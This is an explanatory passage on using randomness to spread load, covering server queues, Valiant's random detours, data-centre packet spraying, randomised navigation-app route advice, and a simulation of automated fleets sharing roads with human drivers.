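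This evidence comes from theory and simulation, but Mitzenmacher mentions that TranSend, a web service used in the 1990s, had the same problem. It updated its load information periodically, and its queue lengths swung rapidly. Its developers solved this by having the system add one to a server's recorded queue whenever it sent that server a task, without waiting for the next update. In the simulations, this method performed better than choosing the shorter recorded queue of two random servers when there were many servers and updates were rare. It requires a central record that every task can change, which independent drivers don't have.

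### Random detours and packet spraying

Another use of randomness needs no measurements. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed sending each packet to a randomly chosen node first and from there to its destination. Suppose a direct link connects every pair of 100 nodes, and each node sends and receives at most 100 units of traffic. If packets instead take the direct link, every link needs a capacity of 100 units, because any node might send all its traffic to a single other node.

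With random detours, each node spreads its 100 units over all the nodes, which puts one unit on each link. On the second leg, each node holds a hundredth of the traffic for any destination, which adds at most one more unit per link. Because the detours do not depend on the traffic, a capacity of about two units per link is enough for every traffic pattern within the limits.

Random detours protect the network against the worst traffic pattern, but they make trips longer. Most packets cross two links instead of one, and if the traffic was already evenly spread, the detours double the load on every link.

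Data centres often have several equally long paths between two machines, so packets can take random paths without a detour. A common method instead sends all of a connection's packets along one path, chosen by a fixed formula that scrambles the connection's addresses. If eight large connections share eight paths this way, the chance that each gets its own path is only 0.24%. Packet spraying chooses a random path for every packet. If each of the eight connections sends 1,000 packets, each path then carries 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 30.

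*The Power of Two Random Choices*, a survey by Mitzenmacher, Richa and Sitaraman, gives general formulas for spreading n items over n places. If each item goes to a random place, the fullest place holds about log n / log log n items. If each item instead goes to the emptiest of d randomly chosen places, the fullest holds only about log log n / log d items, plus a constant. These figures assume that the counts are up to date.

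Spraying can deliver packets out of order, and a purely random sender keeps using a damaged path. If one of eight paths slows to half speed, it still gets an eighth of the packets. Senders that measure congestion can avoid that path, but if they all rely on the same old measurements, they can all switch to the same other path. Which method does better depends partly on how quickly congestion changes compared with the age of the measurements.

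### Route advice for drivers

Navigation apps could cause similar herding on roads. If an app recommends the currently fastest road to all its users, that road may become the slowest, as happened when some language-model agents got the same traffic message. *Adaptive Incentive-Compatible Navigational Route Recommendations in Urban Transportation Networks* (Yang, Lei and Zhu, 2024) proposes giving each user a set of probabilities for the available routes, chosen so that no user would expect to gain by ignoring them. The calculation accounts for drivers who don't use the app.

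They also let the app update its advice during the trip, either for all users in parallel or under a random scheme. In their numerical tests, the parallel scheme did better on compliance, travel time and adaptation to changing traffic. Simultaneous updates need not cause overshooting if the app accounts for how its other users will move.

An app that assigns routes centrally can balance traffic without randomness, for example by sending half of its users down each of two identical roads. Randomness can still help it share the slower routes fairly or stop users from working out when to ignore its advice.

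Li and Duan (2024), in *To Optimize Human-in-the-loop Learning in Repeated Routing Games*, use randomness partly to keep learning about roads that people avoid. In their model, one road has a constant condition and the others switch between good and bad. A navigation app learns a road's current condition only if somebody drives on it. If users always take the road that looks best, they may keep avoiding one that has since improved.

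Li and Duan proved that the total cost to drivers can be arbitrarily many times the best possible, whether the app shares everything it knows or hides it. Their remedy gives each user a random recommendation that depends on what that user has already seen, which brings the worst case close to the best possible. The randomness helps these drivers in the same way that errors helped the model ants on the reopened branch.

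The method also performed close to the best possible on average when tested on recorded data from real roads. The description of Waze and Google Maps as sharing all useful traffic information is an assumption of the model, not a measurement of how the apps divide their users.

*Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2026) models drivers who use competing apps. Each app tries to shorten its own users' trips and may randomise how many of them it sends along each route. Users follow the advice unless they expect another route to save them more than a set tolerance. In a numerical example on the Braess network, a larger tolerance could shorten the average trip. Tolerance works like inertia, and probably helps because it lets the apps keep some drivers off the shortcut. The result could still fall short of the best possible, and a single app serving everyone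 could do better.

When an app randomises how it splits its users between routes, the noise is common to all of them. If one app guides all the drivers on the two identical roads and sends 60% of them along a randomly chosen road each day, the average trip is 1.6 minutes longer than with an even split. If two apps with half the drivers each do this independently, the average extra delay falls to 0.8 minutes, because their imbalances sometimes cancel.

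### Fleets that choose routes together

A company that runs automated vehicles could choose their routes centrally, without having to persuade anyone. *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman et al., 2025) simulates 1,000 human drivers choosing between two routes. After 200 days, a fleet replaces some of the drivers, and its operator decides each day how many vehicles to send each way. The human drivers learn from their own trips and choose partly at random, while the operator knows all the travel times and can predict how many people will take each route.

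A small fleet that minimised its own travel time did better than the human drivers and could slow them down. Once the fleet's share exceeded about 25%, the remaining human drivers gained more than the fleet did. A large fleet has to account for the delays its vehicles cause one another, so it keeps some of them on the slower route, which brings traffic closer to the best possible split.

The fleet's advantage was greatest when it was small and the human drivers chose very randomly. Drivers who choose nearly at random leave the faster route underused, and the fleet can fill it. Noise that would protect a crowd of similar drivers from overshooting can therefore be harmful when some vehicles can predict its effect.

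Slow adaptation could also make traffic worse. When Jamróz and colleagues gave the fleet the goal of making human trips as long as possible, the operator could change its routes faster than people learned, which kept traffic from settling. With a large enough fleet, trips became longer for everyone, including the fleet. These results assume that the operator has very precise information, which Jamróz and colleagues note real fleets would not have.

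None of these four studies tested its advice or its fleet on public roads. Li and Duan came closest by using recorded data, but the drivers never received the advice, so the data cannot show whether they would have followed it or how traffic would have changed.

A navigation company could test whether randomised advice reduces overall travel time by randomising its recommendations in some cities or on some days, recommending the fastest route to everyone in the others, and measuring the travel times of all vehicles, including those not using the app. Comparing two groups of users in the same city on the same day would be misleading, because sending one group on a detour also reduces traffic for the other. The reliability of the result would therefore depend on the number of cities and days, even if millions of drivers took part.
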